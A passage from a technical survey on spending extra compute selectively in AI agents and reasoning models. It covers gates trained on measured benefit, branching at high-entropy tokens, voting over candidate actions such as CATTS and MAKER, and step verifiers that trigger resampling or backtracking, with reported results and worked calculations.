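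A simple linear model did better by predicting the gain from the current state of the game. The 30 percent of steps it ranked highest accounted for 68 percent of the available gain, though that figure comes from the data used to build the model. In a test on new games, branching only where the model predicted a large gain kept 69 percent of the improvement from branching at regular intervals, with 48 percent as many branching points. The improvement per branching point was 1.45 times as high, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 2.28, so targeting may not have been more efficient.

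In another game, Asterix, the gain was spread more evenly, and the top 30 percent of steps accounted for only 1.14 times their proportional share of it. Regular branching raised the average score from 1.4 to 15.8, while the best targeted version reached 5.7 with less than a third as many branching points. The improvement per branching point was about the same, so targeting reduced the computation and the benefit by about the same proportion.

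Most of the gain in Craftax came from keeping a lucky outcome of an action the agent would have taken anyway. This works only when the simulation is the real task, so an agent that sends an email can't simulate seven replies and keep the most favourable one.

### Training a gate on measured benefit

These studies differ in their details, but together they suggest a common recipe:

1. Run the agent on typical tasks and save its state at randomly chosen steps.
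2. From each saved state, finish the task several times with the check and several times without it.
3. Subtract the average result without the check from the average result with it, then subtract the cost of the check.
4. Train a small model to predict this difference from information available at that step.
5. On separate runs, set a threshold that limits how many successful runs the check disturbs, then test the gate on new tasks.

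The continuations without the check are needed because an agent may succeed on a second try by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call this control a placebo. They replay the agent's original action five times from the same state and subtract the original action's success rate from the corrected action's. Their results also show why the fourth step must exclude hindsight. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failed runs after reading them in full, but it was the weakest of five at intervening live, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs.

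The measurements take a lot of compute. With 50 practice runs, four saved steps per run and three continuations each way, a developer needs 1,200 continuations. If each covers half a run on average, that equals 600 full runs. This may be reasonable for an agent that handles thousands of similar tasks a week, but not for a one-off project. Smaller datasets may be enough, since Zhang, Wan and colleagues kept 92 percent of their gain with a quarter of the intervention data.

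The recipe also requires an environment the developer can restore exactly. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that undoing an agent's file edits leaves running programs in their later state, and that replaying every earlier action is slow. *Planarian* (2026) adds that a full restore must cover remote systems such as databases. Canale and Soulis replay the recorded actions and confirm that every result matches the original exactly before they change anything. This is possible in their simulated online shop, but not on a live website whose contents change. A gate that acts during the run needs restoration only for training, but a gate that rolls back finished runs also needs it when deployed.

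A trained gate may well not work on a new model or task. Researchers fitted DIAL, VoS and the Craftax predictor separately for each environment and agent, and the sign reversals on FEVER show how changing the model could make an old gate select the wrong steps. These gates supervised language models with at most 35 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current agents. VoS also needs token probabilities, and stated confidence is a poor substitute where they are unavailable. Gemma, for example, reported complete confidence at 86 percent of its steps on AppWorld. A developer who changes the model, the tools or the kind of check should therefore collect new measurements, or at least run the small pilot that *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends for comparing recoveries with disruptions.

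## Branching at high-entropy tokens within a chain of reasoning

Trying alternatives takes far more resources when each one needs its own copy of the agent's files, programs and web pages than when the model is still reasoning and only text has to be restored. Several methods take advantage of this by splitting a chain of reasoning at individual tokens, usually those with high entropy, and continuing it in more than one way.

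### Forking tokens

The idea rests largely on measurements by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of more than a million tokens of its reasoning. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 percent exceeded 0.672. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in this field, 0.672 equals about 0.97 bits, roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

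The tokens with the highest average entropy were often words that connect parts of an argument, such as "however", "thus" and "suppose". The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy ones *forking tokens* because a different choice there can change the direction of the reasoning.

They tested this by changing the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice of token more random when raised. Lowering it for forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it worked much better for forking tokens than for the others, where it could produce nonsense. These results fit the idea, but some of the difference would arise anyway, because lowering the temperature barely affects tokens the model is already certain of, and raising it for the other tokens disturbs four times as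 many tokens as raising it for the forking ones.

The paper's main result is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a model generates many solutions, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the tokens of successful solutions more likely. Qwen3-32B scored 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025 and 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 when trained on only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy than when trained on all of them. With Qwen3-8B, the two approaches performed about equally. Training on only the other 80 percent did much worse.

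These results show which tokens a model learns most from, but they don't show that branching there finds better answers when the model is in use. Generation also took no less computation, since the model still wrote every solution in full.

### How branching works

Scalena, Zotos and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The model starts to write one solution, token by token.
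2. Before each token, the software computes the entropy over the 20 most likely candidates.
3. If the entropy is below a threshold, the model samples the next token as usual.
4. If it is above the threshold, the software copies the text so far. One copy continues with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely.
5. Each copy can split again, until there are a fixed number of them, such as 32.
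6. When all the copies are finished, the system chooses an answer, for example by majority vote.

Branches take less compute than separate solutions because they share everything before the split. The model writes that prefix once and keeps its intermediate results in memory, where every branch can reuse them. If $N$ solutions of $L$ tokens share their first $P$ tokens, the model generates

$$P + N(L-P)$$

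tokens instead of $NL$. Eight separate solutions of 10,000 tokens take 80,000 tokens. If they split after token 6,000, they take 38,000, and if they split after token 1,000, they take 73,000.

A late split therefore saves the most computation but leaves the least room to change the result. Any mistake in the shared prefix appears in all eight solutions, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among eight solutions generated separately.

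### Where to branch and which branch to keep

*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second test before branching, because entropy can be high at words such as "the" and "it", where the model is only choosing a phrasing. The method branches only if the most likely next token also places an unusually high attention weight on some earlier token, meaning that it draws heavily on that token. The tree can grow to 20 finished answers.

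*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD, a method that keeps a single line of reasoning. GUARD checks entropy only where a new piece of reasoning begins, such as after a blank line, and branches if the value is above the 90th percentile for that response so far. The model then writes three continuations of 200 tokens: one as normal, one starting with "Wait," and one starting with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps only the continuation with the lowest average entropy.

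*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) chooses the branching point after the model has written past it. The model writes the first 2,048 tokens of a solution, the software finds the position with the lowest confidence score, and the model generates 32 continuations from there. A majority vote decides the answer.

EDEN, from Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, is a form of beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. An ordinary beam search has a fixed width. EDEN varies the number of next tokens it tries at each point:

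$$B = \max(1, \lfloor B_{\max}\,\bar{H} \rfloor)$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the entropy divided by its maximum. With $B_{\max}$ at 5, an $\bar{H}$ of 0.4 gives two branches and 0.8 gives four. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an even choice between two tokens has an $\bar{H}$ of only 0.06 and gets a single branch. To branch at such choices, a developer would have to compute the entropy over a shorter list of candidates, which the method allows.

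The table gives selected results. "Any answer" means a question counts as solved if at least one generated answer is right, which helps in practice only if something else can identify the right answer. EAGER-adapt is a version of EAGER that uses the compute saved on easy questions on questions that reached the maximum number of branches.

| Method | Model and test | Compared with | Counted as success | Accuracy without and with the method | Tokens |
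|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGER-adapt | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 32 separate solutions | Any answer | 80% → 80% | 47% fewer |
| EAGER-adapt | DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 32 separate solutions | Any answer | 57% → 47% | 54% fewer |
| Entropy-Tree | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 20 separate solutions | Any answer | 80.6% → 83.4% | Matched on answers, not tokens |
| Fork-Think | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 32 separate solutions | Majority vote | 80.1% → 81.8% | 30% fewer |
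| Fork-Think | DeepSeek-8B, GPQA (science) | 32 separate solutions | Majority vote | 66.9% → 62.1% | 25% fewer |
| GUARD | QwQ-32B, eight benchmarks | Best of several solutions | Final answer | 63.1% → 71.3% | 66% fewer |
| EDEN | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Beam search of width 3 | Final answer | 29.2% → 32.8% | 30% fewer branches explored |

Branching usually saved compute, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. Entropy-Tree beat separate sampling in 15 of 21 model-benchmark pairs, tied in four and lost in two. EDEN scored higher than a majority vote over five solutions on all four benchmarks. It beat beam search on three, but by less than the margins of error.

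EAGER reports improvements on AIME 2025 of up to 37 percent when an answer key shows which questions still need work, and up to 12 percent without one. These figures match the results for its smallest model, SmolLM 3B, which went from about 16 of 30 questions to 22 with the key and 18 without. That model's baseline was unusually weak because it often repeated the same phrase endlessly under ordinary sampling. With the other three models, EAGER-adapt solved at most one more question than separate sampling did.

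### How much the position matters

A method can save tokens without finding the right places to branch. Scalena and colleagues say that most of EAGER's savings come from easy questions, which finish with few branches. They also found that questions with higher entropy peaks had lower success rates (a correlation of about −0.55). Both results suggest that entropy indicates how many solutions a question needs, which is the task-difficulty information discussed earlier, but neither shows that it marks the position where a different choice would help.

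Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether the branching position matters. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, branching at random positions found right answers significantly less often than branching at high-entropy tokens at the same rate. This is good evidence that entropy is useful for producing varied solutions, although it covers only one model and one benchmark.

Fork-Think's results point the other way. Its confidence score is the average log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens:

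$$c_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln P(x_{ij})$$

If two candidates each have a probability of 50 percent, the score is −0.69. If one has 99 percent and the other 1 percent, it is −2.31. The score as printed is therefore lower where the model is more certain, so choosing the lowest score selects a position where the model is confident instead of doubtful. The code may reverse the sign, but the tokens that Fork-Think selected were mostly digits, brackets and operators, which resemble the low-entropy tokens in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*.

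Al-Khalili and colleagues compared ways of choosing where to fork, using DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024. Forking at the lowest score, the highest score or the highest entropy each gave 86.0 percent accuracy, the same as sampling 32 separate solutions. The number of tokens varied by only 5 percent.

The shared prefix doesn't fully explain Fork-Think's savings either. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's separate solutions averaged about 21,000 tokens, but Fork-Think always forked within the first 2,048. Sharing a prefix of that length among 32 solutions could save at most about 9 percent. The actual saving was 30 percent, so the continuations must also have been shorter than the equivalent parts of the separate solutions.

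### Whether the most certain branch is the best

GUARD has the largest accuracy gain in the table, but part of it comes from a separate stopping rule. When less than a fifth of the 10,000-token limit remains and the model writes "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 51.3 percent without GUARD and 59.8 percent with it. Without the stopping rule, GUARD reached only 53.0 percent. Branching also contributed when the rule was in place, since removing any one of the three branches lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points.

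The comparisons with other methods may also contain errors. The paper gives EAGER the same score and length on GPQA for a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one. Another method's results on every benchmark are almost identical across all three model sizes. GUARD's token figures are average output lengths, which may leave out the 400 tokens it discards each time it branches.

Its rule for choosing a branch is harder to justify than its trigger for branching. Zhu and colleagues studied the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3 Pro labeled the errors, and people checked the labels. Entropy rose sharply where an error began, and wrong passages had higher average entropy than correct ones. These findings support branching at high entropy and give some support to preferring a low-entropy continuation.

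But the same study found that after its first error, the model usually continued with coherent reasoning that built on the error. Suppose one branch divides by the wrong number and then does 200 tokens of routine arithmetic, while another stops to work out which number is right. The first branch will probably have lower entropy, so GUARD would keep the wrong one. Repetitive text also tends to have low entropy. The main ablations remove branches or the stopping rule, but none replaces the selection rule with a random choice or a vote, so they don't show whether choosing the most certain branch helps.

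EDEN has a similar weakness, because it selects the most probable text, which isn't necessarily correct. Evans and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, trying more tokens where entropy is higher finds more probable continuations than trying a fixed number at every step with the same compute.

No selection rule can help if all the branches are wrong. When Zhu and colleagues restarted failed solutions from the last sound passage, the model reached a correct answer in just over 20 percent of cases. The other cases may have needed more attempts, or knowledge the model didn't have.

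### Whether high entropy marks a real fork

The main objection to these methods is that most high-entropy tokens may not be decisions. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated "planning" tokens, which set the direction of a solution, from "execution" tokens, which carry it out. To find planning tokens, they collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. One example of a planning phrase is "let's try a different approach".

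More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. A random 30 percent of tokens would include only about 30 percent of the planning tokens, so high entropy detects planning better than chance. But fewer than 10 percent of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, so a system that branched at every high-entropy token would create more than 90 percent of its branches at tokens that weren't planning tokens.

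Some of those branches could still be useful, because the phrase list is incomplete and a token can matter without being part of a plan. For example, choosing a plus sign instead of a minus sign counts as execution under this definition, but it can change the answer. The figure is therefore strong evidence that entropy is a poor way to detect planning, but weaker evidence that it is a poor way to detect consequential choices.

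Interchangeable wordings cause a clearer kind of false alarm. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) studied a model that judged whether two numbers in a financial report referred to the same fact. At one position, the model's likely next tokens were "company" and "company's". At another, they were "2023" and "2024", as the year of a figure. An even split between the two options would have an entropy of 1 bit in either case, but only the choice of year is likely to change the answer.

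This resembles the problem of duplicate actions in a vote, but it is harder to fix. Software can often detect that two clicks open the same page, but it may not be clear whether two words lead to the same conclusion until the model has finished the solution.

### Testing a fork by changing the token

Pang and colleagues address the problem by measuring how each token choice affects the final answer. They take the five highest-entropy positions in a finished response. At each position, they substitute each of the three most likely alternative tokens and have the model finish the response ten times. A position counts as a fork if, for any substitute, more than half of the ten continuations end in a different final answer.

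This removes most synonyms, because swapping "company" for "company's" should rarely change the conclusion. Like the whole-sentence tests in *Thought Anchors*, it measures the effect of a choice directly instead of inferring it from the model's uncertainty.

The test generates 5 × 3 × 10 = 150 continuations per response. If the positions lie halfway through on average, that equals about 75 complete responses, more than twice as many as sampling 32 separate solutions and taking a vote. The test therefore takes far too much compute to use as a live trigger. A developer could instead run it on past responses and train a small model to predict its results, as with gates trained on measured benefit.

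Like the replays described earlier, this test needs a control, because some continuations will reach a different answer by chance. Suppose 30 percent would do so regardless of the token. The chance that at least six of ten continuations reach a different answer is then 4.7 percent for one substitute token, and the chance that this happens for at least one of three substitutes is 14 percent. With five positions tested per response, about half of all responses would contain at least one false fork. Sampling ten continuations from the original token at each position would give an estimate of the background rate, but would require another 50 continuations per response.

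Even a real fork may not be worth branching at, because the test counts a change from a right answer to a wrong one the same as the reverse. The test also covers only high-entropy positions, so it can't find places where the model confidently made a mistake.

### From reasoning to actions

An agent can use all of these methods while reasoning, as long as every branch stops before the agent acts. The branches then produce several proposed actions, and voting or verification can select one. Most of the evidence comes from testing models with at most 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding questions with checkable answers. Scalena and colleagues leave the application to agents as an open question.

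When branches continue past an action, each one needs its own copy of the environment and its own tool runs. Sharing a prefix can still save a lot of work, especially if the earlier steps included slow tests or downloads, but it requires restoring the environment exactly, which raises the difficulties described earlier.

Training environments often meet this condition. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on it to train agents with reinforcement learning. The agent first completes one run. The software computes the entropy of the first token of each step, then selects the steps with the highest values, spaced at least 64 tokens apart. It restores the environment to each of these steps, has the agent sample alternative actions, and continues each one to the end of the task. With five branch points and four actions at each, including the original, this takes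 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 runs.

Each action's score is its result minus the average result of its alternatives. If four actions from the same state lead to results of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and the second scores 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. GRPO, a common training method, compares whole runs from the start of the task, so an action can get credit or blame for what happened before it.

He and colleagues prove that comparing actions from the same state reduces this noise. Suppose half of all runs reach a good state with an 80 percent chance of success, and half reach a bad one with a 20 percent chance. The variance of the results is 0.25 overall but only 0.16 within each state, so comparing runs from the same state removes 36 percent of the variance.

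The method raised success rates by 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points over GRPO and a similar method, using the same compute, in tests on WebShop, ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It also matched the best alternative's performance with 38 percent fewer training updates. The trained agent does not branch, so only the training environment has to be restorable.

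The noise reduction applies at any branch point, whatever its entropy, so these gains don't by themselves show that entropy selects the right steps. Entropy measures only how widely the model spreads its choices, although the paper describes it as well calibrated by construction. In the agent replays and game experiments described earlier, that spread was a poor guide to where another attempt would improve the result.

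## Sampling and voting on contested actions

An agent can also branch over whole actions, proposing several from the same point in a task and carrying out only one. The web agent built by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, uses a method called Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling (CATTS), which takes a vote at every step and calls an arbiter only when the vote is close.

### From several candidates to one action

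The agent runs on the model gpt-oss-120b and chooses among eight tools, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. Before counting votes, software groups proposals that use the same tool on the same part of the page. If proposals differ only in their text, such as two search queries, a language model merges those that mean the same thing and keeps them separate when unsure. The arbiter is the agent's own model with a different prompt, and it sees one example from each group.

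With five candidates and the best margin threshold, votes of 5–0 and 4–1 stand, and anything closer goes to the arbiter.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks and a program that checks the results, and on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites and a language model as judge. The gated rows show the best threshold for each method.

| Method | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
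|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no vote | 38.8% | 96K | 22.6% | 169K |
| Vote among 5 | 42.4% | 460K | 20.2% | 888K |
| Vote among 10 | 43.2% | 920K | 17.9% | 1.7M |
| Vote among 20 | 43.0% | 1.8M | 15.1% | 3.6M |
| 5 candidates, arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442K | 27.4% | 960K |
| 5 candidates, arbiter when entropy is high | 45.5% | 409K | 32.0% | 922K |
| 5 candidates, arbiter when margin is small | 47.9% | 405K | 30.0% | 906K |

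### Why more votes can make an agent worse

On WebArena-Lite, ten votes per step raised success by 4.4 points but used almost ten times the tokens, and ten more votes brought no further gain. On Online-Mind2Web, every increase in votes lowered success. Lee and colleagues suspect that equivalent actions with different wording were still splitting the vote. On a third benchmark, GoBrowse, merging equivalent actions helped only a little, raising success with eight candidates from 83.3 to 84.5 percent. With 16 candidates, success after merging was 82.1 percent, below the 83.3 percent for a single sample.

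Another possible cause is that voting amplifies the model's most common answer. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) explains that, with two possible answers, repetition favours the right one if the model gives it more than half the time and the wrong one otherwise. If a model picks the right action at some step 40 percent of the time, a vote among five samples is right 32 percent of the time, and a vote among 21 is right 17 percent of the time. A long run may contain several such steps, and voting makes the agent less likely to get past them by a lucky guess.

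Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting slightly raised the average accuracy of two small models on hard science problems, but lowered accuracy on 57 percent of the problems for one model and 66 percent for the other.

### When the arbiter overrules a clear vote

Calling the arbiter at every step helped a lot on Online-Mind2Web but barely at all on WebArena-Lite. In one WebArena-Lite run, the agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop. Nine of the ten candidate actions were to scroll down, which was correct because the category was further down the page. The arbiter chose the tenth, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the run failed.

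Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in 495 runs with an arbiter at every step. Success was 46.9 percent when the arbiter never overruled a vote with a margin above 0.7, 36.6 percent when it did so once, and 29.6 percent when it did so more than once. Part of this gap may come from difficulty, since long, difficult tasks give the arbiter more chances to overrule a vote. Comparing arbitration with plain voting gives more convincing evidence. The arbiter lowered success by 4.4 points on tasks with low average entropy and raised it by 4 to 6 points on tasks with higher entropy.

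The arbiter should decide only where it is more accurate than the vote. Suppose one of two candidates is right and the arbiter picks it 80 percent of the time, however the vote splits. If clear votes are right 95 percent of the time, then in 100 such steps the arbiter would spoil 19 right decisions and fix 4 wrong ones. If close votes are right 55 percent of the time, it would spoil 11 and fix 36. The arbiter's prompt omits the vote counts, although the paper's formula includes them, so the arbiter may not know that it is overruling nine samples.

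### How much of the work is targeted

With the margin gate, the agent succeeded on 47.9 percent of WebArena-Lite tasks using 405K tokens, compared with 42.4 percent and 460K for a five-way vote. The difference in success is nine tasks out of 165, and the researchers chose the threshold on those same tasks. The average over all seven margin thresholds, 45.6 percent, is a fairer estimate. The gain over voting was 6.1 points with Qwen3.5-122B but only 1.8 with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

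CATTS still does most of its computation uniformly, because the gate depends on a five-way vote at every step, and even the arbiter runs on 40 to 60 percent of steps. Leaving aside the merging calls, this averages about 5.5 calls per step, compared with 6 when the arbiter always runs. That matches the 8 percent reduction in tokens on WebArena-Lite. Skipping the arbiter can't explain why CATTS also uses fewer tokens than plain voting, which never calls the arbiter. Better decisions probably led to shorter runs. The margin gate scored 9 points higher than an agent that samples once, but used about four times as many tokens.

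A trigger that needs no samples would avoid this extra computation. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) takes extra samples on software tasks only at steps that edit files. This rule takes almost no computation to apply, but it would have missed the failed move at step 2 of the website run, which edited no files.

### Two samples first

Another way to save is to sample in stages. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced a version for single questions, in which the model generates one answer at a time and stops once the leading answer looks secure. For an agent, the model could propose two actions, accept them if they match, and propose three more if they don't. If the first two disagree at a share $d$ of steps, the expected number of samples per step is

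$$2 + 3d$$

In Lee and colleagues' ten-sample data, all candidates agreed at about 40 percent of steps, and the leading action averaged 76 percent of the votes. At those rates, two samples would probably disagree at roughly 30 percent of steps. The staged version would then need an average of 2.9 samples per step instead of 5, or 42 percent fewer.

Staging loses some accuracy because two samples can agree on a mistake. Suppose there are two possible actions and the model picks the right one 70 percent of the time. Two samples agree on the wrong action 9 percent of the time. The staged vote uses 3.3 samples on average and is right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for five votes.

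Two matching samples are fairly weak evidence even about the model's own preference. The stopping rule in *Let's Sample Step by Step* starts from a uniform prior, and after two matching samples it gives an 87.5 percent probability that the leading answer would stay ahead with unlimited sampling. It takes four matching samples to pass 95 percent. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) makes early agreement more informative by having the model solve a problem once in words and once by writing a program.

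*Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) tested staged sampling on an agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model. The agent starts with two samples and adds one at a time until three quarters agree or it reaches a limit of four or eight. On 30 simulated household tasks, each run three times, staging used 39 percent fewer calls than a fixed vote among four and 65 percent fewer than a fixed vote among eight. But success was 36.7 percent in every condition, including a single sample per step, which used less than half as many calls as staging. The model's limited ability probably kept voting from raising success, so the test shows that staging uses fewer calls than fixed voting, but not that either is worth using.

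Voting did appear to help on 50 school mathematics questions, but the difference was only three questions. The staged version with a limit of eight answered 84 percent correctly using 3.6 calls per question, compared with 78 percent for a single answer. With a limit of four, it averaged 2.68 calls, which implies that the first two answers disagreed on 34 percent of questions.

### A million steps with a vote at each one

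*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for voting at every step. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini handled each move, and its prompt contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position.

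MAKER samples answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. With $k = 3$, a step ends after three votes if all agree, while a 2–1 split has to reach at least 4–1. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing the right answer is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that elects the right answer gives a sequence that elects the wrong one. The winner always leads by exactly $k$ votes, so the swapped sequence is only $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the original.

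For a run of $s$ steps to finish without error with probability $t$, the required lead is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(t^{-1/s} - 1)}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}} \right\rceil$$

The vote lead required to accept an action grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, $s$. If each vote is right 99 percent of the time, each extra vote of lead divides the error rate per step by about 99. To have about a 99 percent chance of finishing without error, a run of 100 steps needs a lead of two votes, a run of 10,000 needs three, and a run of a million needs four.

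GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000, so an agent without voting would make about a thousand errors in a run. By the formula, a lead of two would give a 35 percent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would give a 99.9 percent chance. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER made no errors. MAKER also discarded any response that was too long or badly formatted, because such responses often came with confused reasoning.

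The rule takes extra votes at contested steps, but so few steps were contested that nearly all the calls were for the first three votes at each step. Voting everywhere made sense because the steps were almost equally easy. No trigger could have picked out a small group of steps that carried most of the risk, or a large group that was safe to skip. Leaving 1 percent of the steps without a vote would have added about ten expected errors. Votes were also unusually simple to count, since each position had one right move and the software needed only exact matches.

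Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, applied the same lead-by-3 rule to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle whose steps vary in difficulty. The player must swap two equal rows of pieces on a one-dimensional board. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it in 76 percent of runs with 11 pieces per side, 16 percent with 12 and none with 13, although the 13-piece puzzle takes only 195 moves. The model made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Its typical error was dropping one piece when copying a long row of identical ones.

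Their own method targets these steps. It takes several votes on the next move and accepts a unanimous result. If the votes differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions. Success rose to 100, 56 and 76 percent on the three sizes, but the method used about four to five times as many tokens as plain voting. The first vote still requires several samples at every step, and it can be unanimously wrong. For GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces per side, the researchers had to raise the first vote to 70 samples to avoid false agreement.

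### Errors that most samples share

Voting cancels errors that differ between samples. If most samples make the same mistake, voting selects that mistake, and adding votes makes this more likely. With $p = 0.4$, the lead-by-$k$ formula gives a 23 percent chance of choosing the right answer at $k = 3$ and 2 percent at $k = 10$. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found that when the vote was wrong, most of the agreement among samples came from a stable preference for particular wrong answers to a given question.

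Even when the model is usually right, correlated errors reduce the value of each vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the effective number of votes as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3.

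An arbiter also can't correct the vote when every candidate is wrong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, used three models to answer competition mathematics questions and took votes among 16 answers. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43 percent of the time.

They then tried three ways of getting new answers. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Next, the model wrote eight programs, which overruled the vote only if at least six agreed on another answer. This fixed 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced none. A more accurate model could also correct a weaker one's votes, but the combination did not clearly beat the more accurate model alone, even when that model gave only eight answers.

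Adding more models to a vote doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A developer considering a vote among several models should therefore first test the best one alone.

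## Using verifier scores to trigger backtracking and resampling

A verifier that scores each action separately can avoid the mistakes that most of an agent's samples share, because an action proposed by only one sample in ten can still get the highest score. The agent can also use the score to decide when to resample or backtrack, carrying out its first proposal if it scores well and sampling alternatives or going back only if it scores low.

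### What a step verifier predicts

Researchers usually call a verifier that scores individual steps a *process reward model*, and one that scores only finished answers an *outcome reward model*. Process reward models were developed mainly in mathematics between 2022 and 2024, and *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) credits early work by Uesato, Lightman and others. Work on agents came later, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) still describes process reward models for agents as largely underexplored.

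A step verifier can predict either whether a step is correct or whether the state it leads to can still end in success. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested an open verifier of each kind. The Qwen verifier looks for the first error, so they scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The Skywork verifier estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used its latest score.

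The two predictions can differ widely. An agent that carefully edits the wrong file may make no local error while its chance of success falls sharply. A mistyped command is an error, but it wastes only one step if the computer rejects it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* measures the difference. Four language models marked the first mistake in failed coding runs, and the researchers restarted the agent many times from just before and just after 95 of the marked steps. The measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of them, and it fell by 20 percentage points or more at only four. The test could miss small drops because some steps had as few as 16 restarts on each side, but most of the marked mistakes were clearly not the points where the agent's chance of success fell sharply.

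The chance of success is the more useful prediction for deciding whether to make further effort. However, it depends on how many steps remain and on the agent, so the verifier, like the trained gates described earlier, may need retraining when the agent changes.

### Where the labels come from

People can label steps by hand, as they did for Scout, the small verifier described earlier, but this takes a lot of expert time.

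A second method is to run the agent several times from a saved state and count the successes. If six of eight continuations succeed, the label is 0.75, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Training then chooses the verifier $\hat{V}$ that minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the result:

$$\sum_i \left(\hat{V}(\text{state}_i) - \text{result}_i\right)^2$$

The verifier learns from many similar states, so noise in individual labels partly averages out. Producing the labels still takes a lot of compute, as it does for gates trained on measured benefit.

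A third method is to use a stronger model. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 compare several possible actions at each step of a coding task. They first executed each action in a copy of the environment and gave GPT-5.6 the immediate result. This takes less work than finishing every run, but the verifier may learn the stronger model's mistakes.

Newer methods need fewer labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for judging final answers correctly and finds that the verifier also gets better at judging steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels or known answers.

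### Accepting, resampling and going back

A typical system works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action and the verifier scores it.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the agent carries out the action.
3. Otherwise, the agent samples several alternatives from the same state and the verifier scores those too.
4. If the best alternative scores well enough, the agent carries it out.
5. If none does, the system either accepts the best one anyway or goes back one or more steps.
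6. After a fixed number of attempts, the system restarts the task, stops or asks a person.

*LogicTrack* (2026) applies a version of this to written reasoning. A logic solver checks each step, and the system uses both the step's score and the average score so far to decide whether to accept it. If the system rejects the step, it gives the model the verified steps and a short description of the error, and the model continues from there. The average alone would be a poor trigger late in a run, because a step that scores 0.2 after nine steps that score 1.0 lowers the average only to 0.92.

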